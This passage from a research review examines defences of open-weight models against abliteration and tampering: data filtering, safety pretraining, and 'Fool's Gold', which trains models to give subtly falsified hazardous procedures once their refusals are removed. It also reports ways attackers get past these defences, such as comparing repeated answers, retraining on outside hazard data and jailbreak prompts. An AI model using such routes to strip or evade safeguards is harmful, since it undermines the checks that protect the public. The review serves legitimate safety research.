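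These figures look far worse for filtering than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two aren't directly comparable. These figures measure how well a model predicts medical prose, which it can learn partly by picking up vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still scored lower than the document-filtered model at the end of a longer attack, but no longer scored lower than the token-filtered one.

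Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing information explains the resistance at all. Two sets of weights can produce identical outputs yet learn at different speeds, and rewriting the *Deep Ignorance* models in an equivalent form nearly closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the questions used for training. On questions held back from training, the filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60, a difference that could be chance with three runs of each. The attack shows that filtering can't guarantee slow relearning, but it lasted only a few hundred steps, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000.

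### Safety training from the start

Refusing a request is a behavior and doesn't depend on a small set of rare facts. The same is true of toxic language and willingness to help with harm, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering training data works less well against them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues found that training only on text rated safe made a model easier to attack after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting unsafe text as educational material worked better. Adding examples of refusals lowered the attack success rate to 20 per cent, the best result in the study.

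*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training survives a projection. The researchers took six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the earlier project, each pretrained with a different combination of safe-only text, rewritten text, labels marking harmful content, and refusals. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the projection. The version with rewritten text but no labels or refusals at first refused the largest number of harmful prompts, but it stopped refusing many of them after the projection. The version that combined all four kept nearly all of its refusals.

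Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combined training spreads safety over many features, while refusal training alone is fragile. But none of the six versions had refusal training as its only safeguard, so the comparison doesn't show how it performs alone. The attack may also have been weak. It had no effect on Qwen3, although ordinary projection worked well on an undefended Qwen3 8B in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. As Agnihotri and colleagues describe it, their attack subtracts each group's own average before looking for a direction, which removes the difference in means that most attacks use. The study also counted refusals without measuring harm. Its results justify testing safety pretraining against stronger attacks before relying on it.

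### False answers after the attack

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false information about biological threats, and found no convincing improvement over filtering. In Fool's Gold, by contrast, the false answers should appear only after abliteration. To make the training examples, Russinovich changes one critical element in each harmful answer, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. The rest of the answer keeps its original tone and detail, so an attacker can't easily tell which answers to trust.

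The training loss, slightly simplified, is:

L(θ) = −E[log p_A(θ)(d | x)] − E[log p_θ(y | x)] + 2 E[KL(p_θ(· | x′) ‖ p_θ₀(· | x′))]

A(θ) is the model after a simulated abliteration, and θ₀ is the original model. x is a harmful request, y is the original model's refusal, d is the falsified answer, and x′ is a harmless request. Minimising the loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests when unedited and to give the false answer when abliterated. The KL term keeps the unedited model's answers to harmless requests close to the original's. In later rounds, Russinovich attacks the current model, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

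An experiment with a harmless marker word shows that a model can learn to behave differently after the attack. When Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce the marker under simulated abliteration, a real attack raised the marker's average probability from 0.55 per cent to 99.98 per cent. After ordinary training, the attack lowered it from 78.31 per cent to 0.14 per cent.

The main tests covered chemical and biological hazards. A language model judged an answer fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The table gives the percentage of fatally flawed answers after abliteration. The last column gives the percentage of requests for which an attacker could assemble a fully correct procedure by combining 64 answers. A dash means the undefended model did not pass the check needed to interpret this figure.

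| Model | Flawed answers, undefended | Flawed answers, Fool's Gold | Correct procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6 | 89.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8 | 85.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 72.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.9 | 65.4 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.8 | 51.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0 | 50.8 | 62.5 |

An eighth model, Qwen3.5 9B, reached only 20.2 per cent, below the 40 per cent that Russinovich had set in advance as the minimum.

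The judge probably exaggerates the benefit. A human expert confirmed 85.7 per cent of the flaws it had reported, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4 per cent of the answers it had passed. If those rates applied equally to every model, the corrected figures for Qwen3 14B would be:

Fool's Gold: 0.857 × 89.9 + 0.404 × 10.1 ≈ 81 per cent

Undefended: 0.857 × 18.6 + 0.404 × 81.4 ≈ 49 per cent

The improvement falls from 71 points to about 32. Much of the change comes from the undefended model, whose answers were already less reliable than the judge's scores had indicated.

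### Who else gets the false answers?

Attackers can look for errors by comparing repeated answers to the same request, because correct details tend to recur. This worked well on Qwen3.5 27B, as the table shows. It mostly failed on Qwen3 14B, but an attacker who could check every candidate detail would get a correct procedure for 41.7 per cent of requests. A classifier trained on labelled answers could also identify many of the flawed ones, but the attacker would still lack the missing facts. Outside information can supply them, and further training on hazardous material from another source cut Qwen3 14B's flawed answers from 83.4 to 29.5 per cent.

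The defence also does nothing against an attacker who doesn't change the weights. When prompt attacks got past the defended Qwen3 14B's refusals, 18.6 per cent of its answers were flawed, about the same as for the original model. Making the released model give false answers in these cases would risk giving them to ordinary users too.

Some errors also appear in answers to harmless questions. When these questions were about laboratory protocols, the share of correct answers fell by only about 1 percentage point on average before an attack and 3 points after one. But GPT-OSS-20B gave specific wrong values about 5 points more often even before an attack. A laboratory user could find such errors as hard to notice as an attacker would.

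Security researchers and police who use abliterated models for legitimate work would get the same false answers as criminals. So would people who download an edited copy without knowing that the original model had this defence. Russinovich proposes a warning in the model's documentation, but whoever shares an edited copy can omit it, and attackers who read it would know to check the answers.

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In one audit, 6.9 per cent of the defended models' answers could have increased the danger, compared with 1.3 per cent of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says safe deployment would need stronger supervision of the false answers.

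### Safeguards outside the weights

A company that hosts a model can run classifiers on requests and answers, although Rathi and Radford note that low-effort jailbreaks get past these too. Filtering sensitive knowledge out of the training data has the weakness that a model can still use the knowledge if it is supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could take advantage of this by keeping the knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

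Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, including after abliteration. They can also release it in stages, first as a hosted service for a small group and later as published weights, which gives them time to find problems while they can still withdraw the model. Sites that share models can restrict access to versions made for harmful purposes, but WXXI News reports that the developer of Heretic is working to keep his tool available if those sites remove abliterated models.

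None of these measures reaches a downloaded copy, which its user can run offline and without the classifiers.
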